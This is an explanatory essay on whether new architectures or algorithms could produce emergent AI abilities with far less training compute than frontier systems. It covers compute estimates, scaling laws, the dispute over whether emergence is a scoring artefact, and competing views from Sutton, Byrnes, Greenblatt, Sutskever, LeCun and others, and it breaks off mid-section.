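# Could new architectures or algorithms produce emergent AI abilities at far smaller scale than today's frontier systems?

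## Emergence, scale and what the question asks

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Its predictions depend on its parameters, which are adjustable numbers, and a modern model has many billions of them. Developers train the model by feeding it text in small pieces called tokens (a word or part of a word) and adjusting the parameters so that the next prediction is slightly better. Since about 2020, the most dependable way to get a better model has been to use more parameters and more text, and therefore more computation. Researchers also noticed that some abilities, such as adding three-digit numbers, were missing from small models but present in large ones, and they called these abilities emergent.

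Whether frontier systems need so much computation is an open question. A different architecture (the design of the network) or training method might produce the same abilities, or new ones, with a hundredth of the computation or less. The answer also matters to governments, because several laws apply extra rules to models based on the amount of computation used to train them.

### Training compute

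Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or one multiplication. Most language models are transformers, a network design from 2017, and for an ordinary transformer a simple rule gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. The model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition to make a prediction, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more operations. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^9 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^22 FLOP. The rule reproduces historical figures well. For GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, the rule gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP,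 and *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists 3.14 × 10^23.

Because the rule multiplies two quantities, a model can be small in one sense and not in the other. The 1-billion-parameter model in the example would fit on a phone. Training it would still take about two and a half times the compute of the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, because it trains on over thirty times as much text. (The rule also needs an amendment for "mixture-of-experts" models, which send each token through only part of the network. There, only the parameters in use count.)

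Training compute excludes the compute used to run the model afterwards, which is roughly two operations per parameter per token and can add up. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe a growing role for learning at "inference time", when somebody queries the model. Familiar examples are OpenAI's o1 and o3, which work through a long chain of intermediate steps before answering and score higher when given more compute per question. It is hard to judge how impressive these gains are, because OpenAI plotted them against the logarithm of compute, so each equal step to the right multiplies the compute used. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that o1's gains look much like those of brute force on such a chart. Its author guesses that o1 does better than brute force, but has little data to go on. A small model that makes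 up for its size by running a thousand times longer on every question saves training compute but is still expensive to run. Anyone who reports the same ability for far less compute should therefore specify whether they mean training or inference compute.

### Loss and scaling laws

Developers track a model's progress with a number called the loss, its average error in predicting text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words, and its loss on "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to that word. A token assigned a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, one assigned 0.1 has a loss of 2.30, and one predicted correctly with certainty has a loss of zero. The model's loss is the average over every token in a test text, and lower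 is better. Some researchers prefer perplexity, the exponential of the loss, which carries the same information.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives the loss as a function of compute, parameters or data. For compute, a simple version is:

L(C) = E + A / C^α

Here C is the training compute and L is the loss. E is the loss that remains however much compute is used, because text is never fully predictable. A is a constant, and α is the scaling exponent, which sets how fast the loss falls as compute grows. Wei and colleagues note that curves of this type have held over more than seven orders of magnitude, a factor of ten million. This regularity is useful because a developer can fit the curve on small runs and estimate the loss of a large one.

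The exponent is usually small, so a modest improvement in loss can correspond to a large saving in compute. If α is 0.05, for example, a hundred times more compute divides the part of the loss above the floor by 100^0.05, or about 1.26, which reduces it by about a fifth. A new method that reduced that part by a fifth at every budget would therefore match the old method's loss with about a hundredth of the compute. This is one reason not to dismiss the idea of a hundredfold saving out of hand.

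Loss doesn't capture everything that makes a model capable. AI companies rarely publish their loss curves, but in late 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic did. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for using loss to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage of training, on bulk text, but doesn't account for reinforcement learning, a later stage that teaches the model to solve science problems and write code. Later stages can matter a great deal. GPT-5 was a new state of the art, yet OpenAI used less compute to train it than to train GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* attributes this to the company's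 work on scaling up post-training, meaning all training after pretraining.

Another limitation of loss is that it averages over all kinds of text, so we can't tell from a low loss whether a model can add. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) partly address this in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They found that, at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, a simple power law in compute describes the logarithm of accuracy on several popular tests. But the abilities people call emergent are ones that small models lack altogether, so results from small models provide very little basis for fitting such a curve.

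### Emergent abilities

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent when smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. As compute increases, test scores stay near the level of random guessing until some critical scale, then rise well above that level, so the rise can't be predicted by extrapolating from smaller models. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, call this the most used definition in the academic literature. Researchers dispute whether the jumps are real or come from how the tests are scored.

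Arithmetic is the standard example of an emergent ability. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, until the 13-billion-parameter version, trained with 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, scored sharply higher. Google's LaMDA models followed the same pattern, but their scores rose only at about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly five times as much compute. The next smaller LaMDA model used almost exactly as much compute as the successful GPT-3 model and still failed. So compute alone did not determine when the ability appeared, even in the data that made emergence famous.

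The published thresholds are also rough. On MMLU, an exam-style test covering 57 subjects, DeepMind's Chinchilla with 7 billion parameters (8.5 × 10^21 FLOP) did no better than guessing, while Chinchilla with 70 billion (5.6 × 10^23 FLOP) did far better. Wei and colleagues had no Chinchilla model in between, so the ability might have appeared anywhere in that 66-fold range of compute. The published threshold is the compute of the smallest model they tested that beat chance. If a later model beats chance on MMLU with a fiftieth of that compute, part of the apparent efficiency gain may be due to the lack of earlier tests in that range.

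Another case from the same paper is a reason for caution about new architectures, because more scale was enough where experts had suspected the design. In the Word in Context test, a model has to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance, even at its largest size. Its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was to blame, and suggested trying a "bidirectional" model, which takes in the text on both sides of a word. Google's PaLM later passed the test without that change, at 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, eight times GPT-3's compute. A bidirectional model might also have passed, and with less compute.

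### Reaching the same ability with less

Wei and colleagues write that the scale at which an ability first appears "is not an immutable property of the ability", and they devote a section of their paper to how new architectures, better data and improved training might lower it. Their main example comes from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. On 14 of its tasks, a medium-sized PaLM model scored above random, while the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models performed close to random.

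| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Result on the 14 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 674 billion | 5.54 × 10^23 | near random |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.14 × 10^23 | near random |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 780 billion | 2.90 × 10^23 | above random |

The result is real, but PaLM used about 48% less compute than LaMDA and only about 8% less than GPT-3. The reduction in parameters was much larger, but training on more text offset most of it. The result is good evidence that compute does not decide everything, but almost no evidence that compute could be cut a hundredfold.

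Nobody knows what made the difference. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM's training data, which had more code and more languages than LaMDA's, may have contributed, along with design details such as splitting numbers into separate digits. Testing each difference separately would have meant training many large models, which would have been prohibitively expensive. For one task, answering questions in Persian, a model needed both PaLM's training data and 62 billion parameters.

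Their other examples involve bigger reductions in size. Researchers at Google first found that fine-tuning on written instructions (a short extra round of training) helped only models of 68 billion parameters or more. Another group soon got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture, which has separate parts for taking in text and producing it. OpenAI then added training on human feedback, and human raters preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of much larger models. That preference does not by itself show that the small model gained a new skill, because raters were judging how useful the answers were, and a model can become much more useful just by learning to do what people ask.

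### The frontier in 2026

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time, trained with close to the largest amount of compute then in use. Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. In December 2026, Our World in Data reported that the highest estimate in Epoch's database was for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released that September, at about 9.4 × 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP). The previous record was about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4.

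These compute figures are estimates with wide margins. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, Epoch's most confident figures could be off by a factor of three in either direction, its likely ones by a factor of 10, and its speculative ones by a factor of 31. About half of the notable models in the database have no compute figure, and many of these are the newest. Where a developer discloses little, Epoch sometimes infers a model's compute from its test scores. This assumes that models with similar scores used similar compute, so a small model with a much better training method would be recorded as a large one.

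The top figure may not be typical, either. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that pushed the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP each, and many used far less (reported by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). On the forum LessWrong, backslashN adds in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the figure includes post-training. A reply there notes that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more, since the statement covers only "most" models. Even so, some of the leading models of 2026 used at most a ninth of the compute estimated for GPT-6 Astra.

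A tenfold difference in training compute is therefore within the normal range among frontier models, and within the error of many estimates. To count as "much smaller", a model should use at most a hundredth of the training compute of the model it is compared with. By the rule above, that could mean a tenth of the parameters and a tenth of the text. For a comparison with GPT-6 Astra, the limit is about 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

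Whether a model counts as small depends on what it is compared with, because frontier compute keeps growing. At fivefold growth a year, it rises a hundredfold in just under three years. The largest PaLM model was very large for 2022, but it used about 370 times less compute than GPT-6 Astra. Suppose a developer in 2026 trains a model with 10^24 FLOP and it can do four-digit sums. The model is tiny by current standards, but GPT-3 did the same with a third of the compute in 2020. The fair comparison is with the training run in which an ability first appeared or, if no model has it yet, with the largest runs at the time.

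### Three different claims

People who expect great things of small models may have quite different things in mind. Three claims in particular tend to run together:

1. The catch-up claim: abilities that large models already have become available, some time later, for at least 100 times less training compute.
2. The small-first claim: an ability that no frontier model has appears first in a much smaller model.
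3. The generality claim: a single much smaller model can competently do a wide enough range of distinct tasks to count as general-purpose.

Nearly all the evidence from 2022 bears on the catch-up claim. PaLM's 14 tasks point in its direction, though the saving is far too small to establish it. Even if small models keep catching up, they may never take the lead, because developers who are catching up have help that is unavailable to developers seeking an ability no model has yet. They know the ability is possible, and they have a test for it. They may also be able to train on a larger model's outputs, a technique called distillation, in which case part of the larger model's compute has indirectly gone into the small one. Wei and colleagues likewise describe researchers first discovering an ability in a large model and then bringing it to smaller ones through further research.

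The generality claim needs separate evidence because successes on single tasks don't show that a model is general unless one model achieves them all. Breadth may also limit how small a model can be. A model that answers questions on history, law and medicine without looking anything up must store the facts, and Wei and colleagues suggest that this may require enough parameters to hold a compressed version of the knowledge. A better training method could plausibly let much smaller models do arithmetic without reducing the number of parameters needed to store facts.

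The small-first and generality claims are also independent of each other. A small model as broad as GPT-3 would be evidence of generality even if larger models had been able to do the same things for years. A small model that solved one kind of problem that no frontier system could solve would support the small-first claim, even if it were useless at everything else.

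## Three answers and the case for each

People who have thought hard about how much compute advanced AI requires give three different answers. Many expect new or broad abilities to keep needing enormous training runs. Others expect the newest abilities to keep appearing in the largest models, but expect each ability to need little compute within a few years of its first appearance. A few expect somebody to find a different kind of learning algorithm that reaches general intelligence on hardware a hobbyist could buy. Some people hold parts of more than one answer, and several well-known researchers expect a new kind of algorithm without predicting that it will need little compute.

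### Scale stays necessary

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the best-known case for scale in a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that make use of computation are the most effective in the end, "and by a large margin".

In each of his examples, experts were disappointed to see search or learning beat methods built on human knowledge. The program that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive search through possible moves, while researchers had tried to encode what human players understand about the game. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, once programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that relied on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.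 In computer vision, neural networks replaced the detectors for edges and cylinders that researchers had designed by hand.

Sutton's explanation is mostly economic. Computation gets exponentially cheaper, but researchers plan their projects as if they will always have the computer they have now. On a fixed computer, building in human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a system, so they do that, and it works for a while. Progress then levels off, and by that time far more computation is available. A method that can use it, through search or learning, overtakes the one built on human knowledge.

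If Sutton is right, a small model that succeeds early won't stay ahead for long. If a new architecture does well because its designers built in assumptions about the task, Sutton would expect the advantage to disappear as available compute grows. If it does well because it is a better general learner, a bigger version should do better still, and the companies with the most compute will train that version.

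That argument doesn't rule out a small model matching an older, larger one. To rule that out, defenders of scale need a premise about breadth, and Sutton supplies the start of it. He calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex", meaning that space, objects, other agents and so on have no simple description that a programmer could write in, so a system has to learn them. Much of what a general system must learn is also rare. Suppose a model has to see a fact 100 times in its training text to learn it. A fact that appears once in a million tokens then takes 100 million tokens of training, and one that appears once in ten billion takes a trillion. A better algorithm might learn each fact the first time it appears. On these invented numbers, that would cut the training text a hundredfold, but the rare fact would still take about ten billion tokens. The model also needs enough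 parameters to hold everything it has learned. Sutton gives no figures of this kind. His essay is about which methods win, and his readers have to add the step from "minds are complex" to "general models need a lot of compute".

When developers began to get less from pretraining alone, they also began to scale up reinforcement learning. Kourabi and Patel (2026), analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, write that major gains in capability now come from using more compute for this training. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* raises the possibility that growth in compute drives much of the apparent progress in algorithms, because the most valuable innovations save more compute at larger scales.

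Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, took a similar view of future systems in early 2025, when many people thought the Chinese company DeepSeek had just refuted it. He acknowledged in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek had in some respects come close to the American frontier at lower cost. But he still expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, as the news site 404 Media reported.

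Sutton's position offers only limited support for scaling up large language models (LLMs). *The Bitter Lesson* names two methods that can make use of unlimited computation, search and learning, and people who quote it tend to forget search. According to a blogger at youngju.dev (2026), Sutton's position implies that LLMs may be the largest attempt yet to build in human knowledge, because they learn from text that people wrote and do little to create new data by interacting with the world. So a person can accept everything in the essay and still expect a different algorithm to replace today's, but the essay gives reason to doubt that the replacement will work best on a small computer.

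### Cheaper every year, but new at the frontier first

A different group takes falling costs for granted and asks who benefits. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, start from a simple model:

p = f(b)

Here b is the compute budget, p is the resulting model's performance (its loss, for example), and f is the quality of the algorithms. Performance rises with the budget. As researchers improve their methods, f also improves, so the same budget yields better performance than it did the year before.

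An improvement in f lowers the budget needed to reach a given performance, so more people can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. It also raises the performance that a given budget buys, for the richest developers as well as for everyone else, which they call the performance effect. They distinguish performance, which they assume improves smoothly, from capabilities, the problems a model can solve, which may appear abruptly once performance is high enough.

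An invented example shows both effects. Suppose ability X would take 10^27 FLOP with today's methods, and better methods cut this tenfold every period. A large company can use 10^26 FLOP on a training run, a smaller firm 10^24 and a hobbyist 10^22, and these limits stay fixed.

| Period | Compute needed for X (FLOP) | Who can train a model with X | Compute that would match the large company's model using period-0 methods (FLOP) |
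|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^27 | nobody | 10^26 |
| 1 | 10^26 | the large company | 10^27 |
| 3 | 10^24 | the smaller firm too | 10^29 |
| 5 | 10^22 | the hobbyist too | 10^31 |

The small-first claim is false in every row. The second column shows the access effect. By period 5, X takes a ten-thousandth of the compute that the company first used for it, a far larger reduction than the catch-up claim requires. The last column shows the performance effect. While the hobbyist waited for X, the company's models improved as much as if its budget had grown 100,000-fold, and they may have abilities that nobody else's models have.

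Pilz and colleagues measure the budget in dollars, which combines the effects of better algorithms and cheaper chips. Only better algorithms reduce training compute, so a fall in price overstates the saving in compute. In one of their examples, training a program to label photographs from the ImageNet collection with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of at least 200-fold. They report that the price performance of AI chips doubled about every two years, which gives a factor of 4 over that period. The compute required for the task halved every nine months, which gives a factor of about 40. Together these factors account for most of the fall in price, but the saving in FLOP over those four years was about 40-fold, which is less than a hundredfold.

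The leader's advantage in loss can narrow as performance rises. Suppose better methods save the same fraction of compute at every budget. Under the earlier scaling law, again with an exponent of 0.05, the smaller firm, with a hundredth of the company's compute, then always has about 1.26 times as much loss above the floor E. But that loss shrinks for both. If the company's starts at 1.00 and the firm's at 1.26, five periods of tenfold efficiency gains reduce them to 0.56 and 0.71, narrowing the gap from 0.26 to 0.15.

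A narrower gap could mean that small developers have nearly caught up in practice. Pilz and colleagues point out that this happens where a task has a ceiling. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, for example, and a better one is of little use. But in share trading or a lawsuit, being slightly better than the opponent can be worth a great deal. And if a new ability appears abruptly at some level of loss, a developer with even a small lead will reach it first.

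In this model the large company comes first because everybody uses the same f. A small developer with a private method g could overtake it if g(10^24) were better than f(10^26), which the equations allow. Pilz and colleagues expect private methods to favour the leaders, since the large companies can hire the best researchers and have become more secretive. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019 but published almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Large companies have also raised their budgets much faster than others, which widens the gap.

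They allow for exceptions in specialised models. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structure, took about 10^20 FLOP by their figure, roughly three thousand times less than GPT-3, from the same year. So a small model can be the first to do something important, but they claim that most new abilities, including most dangerous ones, will first appear in general-purpose models trained with a lot of compute.

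Amodei also belongs in this group. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, he predicted that several companies would soon produce models of current quality very cheaply (the access effect), and that several, probably including DeepSeek, would spend much more on much more powerful ones (the performance effect).

Estimates of catch-up speed vary widely. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that the compute needed for a known level of capability will fall about twentyfold in a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold. A hundredfold reduction would take about a year and a half at the twentyfold rate and nearly seven years at the twofold rate.

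### A different algorithm on little hardware

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, thinks both groups are extrapolating from the wrong kind of AI. He estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance treat LLMs as being on a smooth path to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly everything. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) instead expects a small group with a few chips to reach superintelligence suddenly, using an algorithm nobody has yet discovered. He strongly hopes they fail, at least until somebody knows how to make such a system safe.

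Byrnes's case begins with what he calls a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", a single learning algorithm that can learn almost anything. His evidence is the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which he describes as about 100 million repeating units that all run roughly the same algorithm and start with almost no knowledge. Readers who doubt this account of the cortex can consider the whole brain instead. Its design has to fit in the genome, which is rather small, and it changed little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet it enabled humans to invent farming, computers and rockets, none of which evolution could have prepared them for.

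He thinks LLMs lack this core. They get nearly all their power from imitating human text, which produces impressive abilities quickly but makes it unclear how to go far beyond what people already know. His test case is founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars of revenue a year. Humans can do this without help from any higher being, but he doesn't believe an LLM will ever do it without help from humans, whatever developers add to it. He says he is only stating this belief, not arguing for it.

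Byrnes also has a reply to the argument from breadth. There are 8 billion copies of roughly one brain design, and if one of them wants to become an industrial designer, it learns how. Nobody has to breed a new kind of human first. General intelligence, as he uses the term, consists in being able to work things out, so a general system could start with very little knowledge and study whatever a job requires. The long tail of rare facts would still exist, but the system wouldn't have to learn all of it in advance. (It would have to do some of that learning later, and this also takes computation, though a designer who never practises medicine can skip the medical part.)

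The claim about compute follows from treating this as a new algorithm with its own scaling law. Researchers already know that different designs have different curves, as transformers and the older LSTM networks do, so Byrnes sees no reason why the curves for LLMs should apply to whatever comes next. He guesses, based largely on his views about what the brain computes, that one gaming graphics card (GPU) would be enough to train and run a human-level system. He also puts the training compute at a thousandth or less of what developers were using for LLMs in 2022.

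Byrnes's reference point is GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so a thousandth is 2 × 10^22. That is slightly less than the training compute of the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 model that first managed three-digit sums, and almost 50,000 times less than the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Byrnes expects that researchers would use something like ten H100s, a common data-centre chip, and finish in a couple of weeks. An H100 does at most about 10^15 operations a second at the precision usual in training, so ten of them would need a little over three weeks for 2 × 10^22 FLOP, which is close to his estimate. A single gaming GPU would take years, while Byrnes guesses "many months", so he may have an even lower figure in mind. None of these numbers is meant to be exact.

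Byrnes argues that the new algorithm would not need decades of refinement. If it did, low compute would not produce a sudden jump. He estimates that going from the first impressive results to superintelligence might take 0 to 30 person-years of research. His analogy is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Getting such a system to the level of a skilled human is hard because it has no human games to imitate, but the same process then carries it past human level with little extra effort.

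Byrnes added an argument from the history of LLMs in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He judged that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the well-tuned transformer itself, had saved less than a factor of ten. If so, researchers get close to the limit of any one approach fairly fast, and very large savings come from switching to another. He doesn't consider this strong evidence.

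Byrnes argues that such an algorithm could exist even though nobody has found it yet. He admits that overlooked breakthroughs with huge profit potential are rare, but he names a few, including wheels on suitcases. Statisticians were confused about cause and effect for decades until Judea Pearl and others worked out an elegant framework. He expects people to discover the algorithm themselves, using LLMs as research aids like Google and programming tools.

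The most substantial reply to Byrnes, a comment on his post by Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, extends the argument about the frontier to algorithms that don't exist yet. Greenblatt argues that before anyone has the finished algorithm, somebody will have a worse version, perhaps one that needs a thousand times more compute than a human brain. A company with a giant data centre could run that version at a useful scale, but a hobbyist couldn't. He therefore expects a much larger cluster to produce a system that automates big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. Developers might also combine the early version with an LLM or train it on human text, and either would make the change more gradual. He finds the appeal to simplicity unconvincing, since the core of a modern LLM would fit in a 30-page guide and still took many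 years of work.

Byrnes had already argued that a gradual transition needs a bottleneck that takes a long time to remove but still lets the unfinished system do impressive things, and he couldn't think of one. Greenblatt suggests the bottleneck could be the slow work of making the algorithm as efficient as the brain.

### A new paradigm, but not necessarily a cheap one

Byrnes expects a new paradigm (a different basic approach to building AI) that runs on a gaming GPU. This is a much stronger position than expecting a new paradigm alone, though people often group Byrnes with other prominent critics of scaling.

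Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, a company that has raised $3 billion. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. Now, he said, research is back, "just with big computers". He doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what AI can do. Companies liked scaling, he said, because adding compute and data to a known recipe makes the model better, which made it a less risky investment than research.

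Sutskever thinks current models generalise poorly. He compares two students learning competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models resemble the first. Evolution may explain why people learn to see and move so easily, but it can't have prepared them for mathematics or programming, which are too recent. He concludes that people may simply have better machine learning. He also imagines a superintelligence as a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but learns every job quickly, which is close to Byrnes's reply about breadth.

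He is much more cautious than Byrnes about compute. He thinks a company can show that a new idea works without the largest computers, but he agrees that more compute helps build the best system. He also allows that human neurons might do more computation than people assume, which would make human-like learning harder to reproduce.

Learning from less data also doesn't automatically save compute. A model that learned from a thousandth of the text, but did a thousand times more computation on each word, would take the same amount of compute to train. People excited about human-like learning often overlook this, because humans' most obvious advantage over LLMs is how little they need to read.

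Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is much harsher about LLMs. In a talk reported by Brown University (2026), he called the industry's bet that they will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". He proposes instead a world model, a system that can plan because it predicts the results of its actions. In another talk, partly transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said that such systems should learn from sensory input such as video, and that they need consistent memory, planning and reasoning. At the 2026 RAISE Summit, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026), he granted that LLMs can write code and pass the bar exam, but called them essentially useless for real signals such as video or data from industrial sensors.

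None of this means that world models will be cheap to train, since video involves a lot of data. Smith (2025) reported in *Fortune* that LeCun's company, AMI Labs, was discussing a valuation of about $3.5 billion before it had launched, and according to Brown University it went on to raise over $1 billion. Companies spend money on many things besides training, so these figures show only that LeCun's investors aren't counting on a gaming GPU being enough.

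François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles for testing AI, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can produce skill with enough training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills from limited experience. By that measure, a small model that learns new tasks quickly could be more intelligent than a huge one that has been trained on everything. In 2025 he co-founded a laboratory, Ndea, to combine neural networks with program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a short program that solves a problem. His measure concerns experience rather than compute, though, and searching through possible programs can take a great deal of compute.

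### Where the answers part

The three answers lead to different predictions about the catch-up, small-first and generality claims. Sutskever's and LeCun's views don't fit any one answer, because a new paradigm could need little compute or a lot.

| Claim | Scale stays necessary | Cheaper every year, new at the frontier first | Different algorithm on little hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch-up: known abilities for 100 times less compute | for narrow skills, but not for broad ability | yes, after some years | yes, with far larger savings |
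| Small-first: a new ability appears first in a much smaller model | no | only in specialised models | yes, perhaps with little warning |
| Generality: one much smaller model is general-purpose | no | yes, but behind the frontier of its day | yes, and ahead of the frontier |

Behind these predictions lie five disagreements:

1. What fixes the scale at which an ability appears. If the main requirement is a low enough loss, any cheaper route to that loss should bring the ability with it. If a model must first meet a long tail of rare facts and skills, there is less to save.
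2. Whether efficiency gains depend on scale. The hobbyist in the example above gets the same tenfold gains as the large company. If the best methods save much less on small budgets, access spreads more slowly than the example suggests.
3. What small models with new architectures have achieved. Byrnes can be right even if none has yet done anything remarkable, but a small general model that beat the frontier would be very hard to reconcile with the other two answers.
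4. What the human brain shows about the compute required. Byrnes treats it as proof that a cheap general learner is possible. That depends on how much computation a brain performs, and on how much of its ability evolution had already paid for.
5. Whether somebody can find a breakthrough without large compute. An algorithm that needs only a few chips to run might still take thousands of large experiments to discover, and in that case the big laboratories would probably find it first.

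## What fixes the scale at which an ability appears

Wei and colleagues defined emergent abilities by their absence from smaller models, but this definition doesn't specify what the smaller models are missing. A small model might already have most of the ability but get no credit for it on the test. It might have learned too little from its training text, or have too few layers or too little capacity to store facts. A new method can't fix all of these equally well.

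### Jumps that come from the scoring

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many jumps in ability come from how researchers score answers. Many tests give no credit for partly right answers. If a problem takes ten steps, and a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10.

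| Accuracy per step | Loss per step | Accuracy on the whole answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.82 |

The loss per step falls by a factor of five to seven from each row to the next. If it follows a power law in compute, the three models are roughly evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale of compute. Their accuracy on individual steps improves steadily, but their accuracy on final answers stays near zero and then jumps. On a test of only 100 problems, the weakest model has about a 90% chance of getting none right, so a researcher could easily conclude that it can't do the task at all.

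Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3 models' answers to multiplication and addition problems, counting wrong tokens instead of wrong answers. Performance then improved fairly smoothly with model size instead of jumping. When they generated more test problems, they found that even the smallest models did better than chance. On BIG-Bench, over 92% of the abilities that researchers had labelled emergent appeared under two scores: an exact match with the right answer, and a multiple-choice score that depends only on the model's top choice. They also produced a jump on purpose in small networks that compress and rebuild images. The networks' average error fell smoothly with size, but under a strict cutoff for success, the share of images they rebuilt successfully rose sharply.

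Partial credit can also mislead. Berti and colleagues give the example of a model that adds 4237 and 5487 and answers 2724 instead of 9724. Only one digit is wrong, so the answer gets most of the credit, although it is off by 7,000. Another popular score, the Brier score, adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the right answer, so lower is better. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that on four-option questions, a model that always answers A with complete confidence scores 1.5, while one that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. The second model's score is half the first's, although neither model's answers depend on the question.

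Performance on some tasks jumps even when the score gives partial credit. Berti and colleagues list a task on the periodic table, transcription into the phonetic alphabet, and translation from French to English. Translation is the weakest example, because Schaeffer and colleagues show that its usual score, BLEU, can also jump. BLEU rewards matching sequences of up to four words, and a perfect three-word translation scores zero because it contains no four-word sequence. MMLU is a better example. Du and colleagues tracked the probability that their models gave to the correct option, which can rise by any amount, and still found a flat stretch followed by a climb. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*.

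There is also evidence of gradual change from a larger set of models. Berti and colleagues describe work by Sun and Wang (2025), who analysed two snapshots of a public leaderboard, with 1,186 and 4,569 models, and found no sharp transition on any of twelve tests. Pooling the models could hide jumps, though, if different model families jump at different sizes.

The dispute matters less for small models than its fame suggests. *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a post by the computer scientist Boaz Barak on the blog Windows on Theory, compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jump grows smoothly with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises abruptly. Barak argues that many real tasks work the same way, because one wrong step in a long chain of reasoning can ruin the answer. Smooth underlying improvement makes the jump in ability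 less mysterious, but it doesn't make the last few points of accuracy any easier to gain. It does remove one reason for pessimism, because if nothing special happens at the scale of the jump, a method that makes each step a little more reliable moves the jump to a smaller model. For example, raising the accuracy per step from 0.8 to 0.9 more than triples the score on a ten-step problem, from 0.11 to 0.35.

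### A low enough loss

Du and colleagues proposed that an ability appears when the loss falls below a certain value, whatever the size of the model. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested copies saved throughout training. By the usual estimate, training the smallest model took about 2.7 × 10^22 FLOP and training the largest took about 4.8 × 10^23, roughly 18 times as much.

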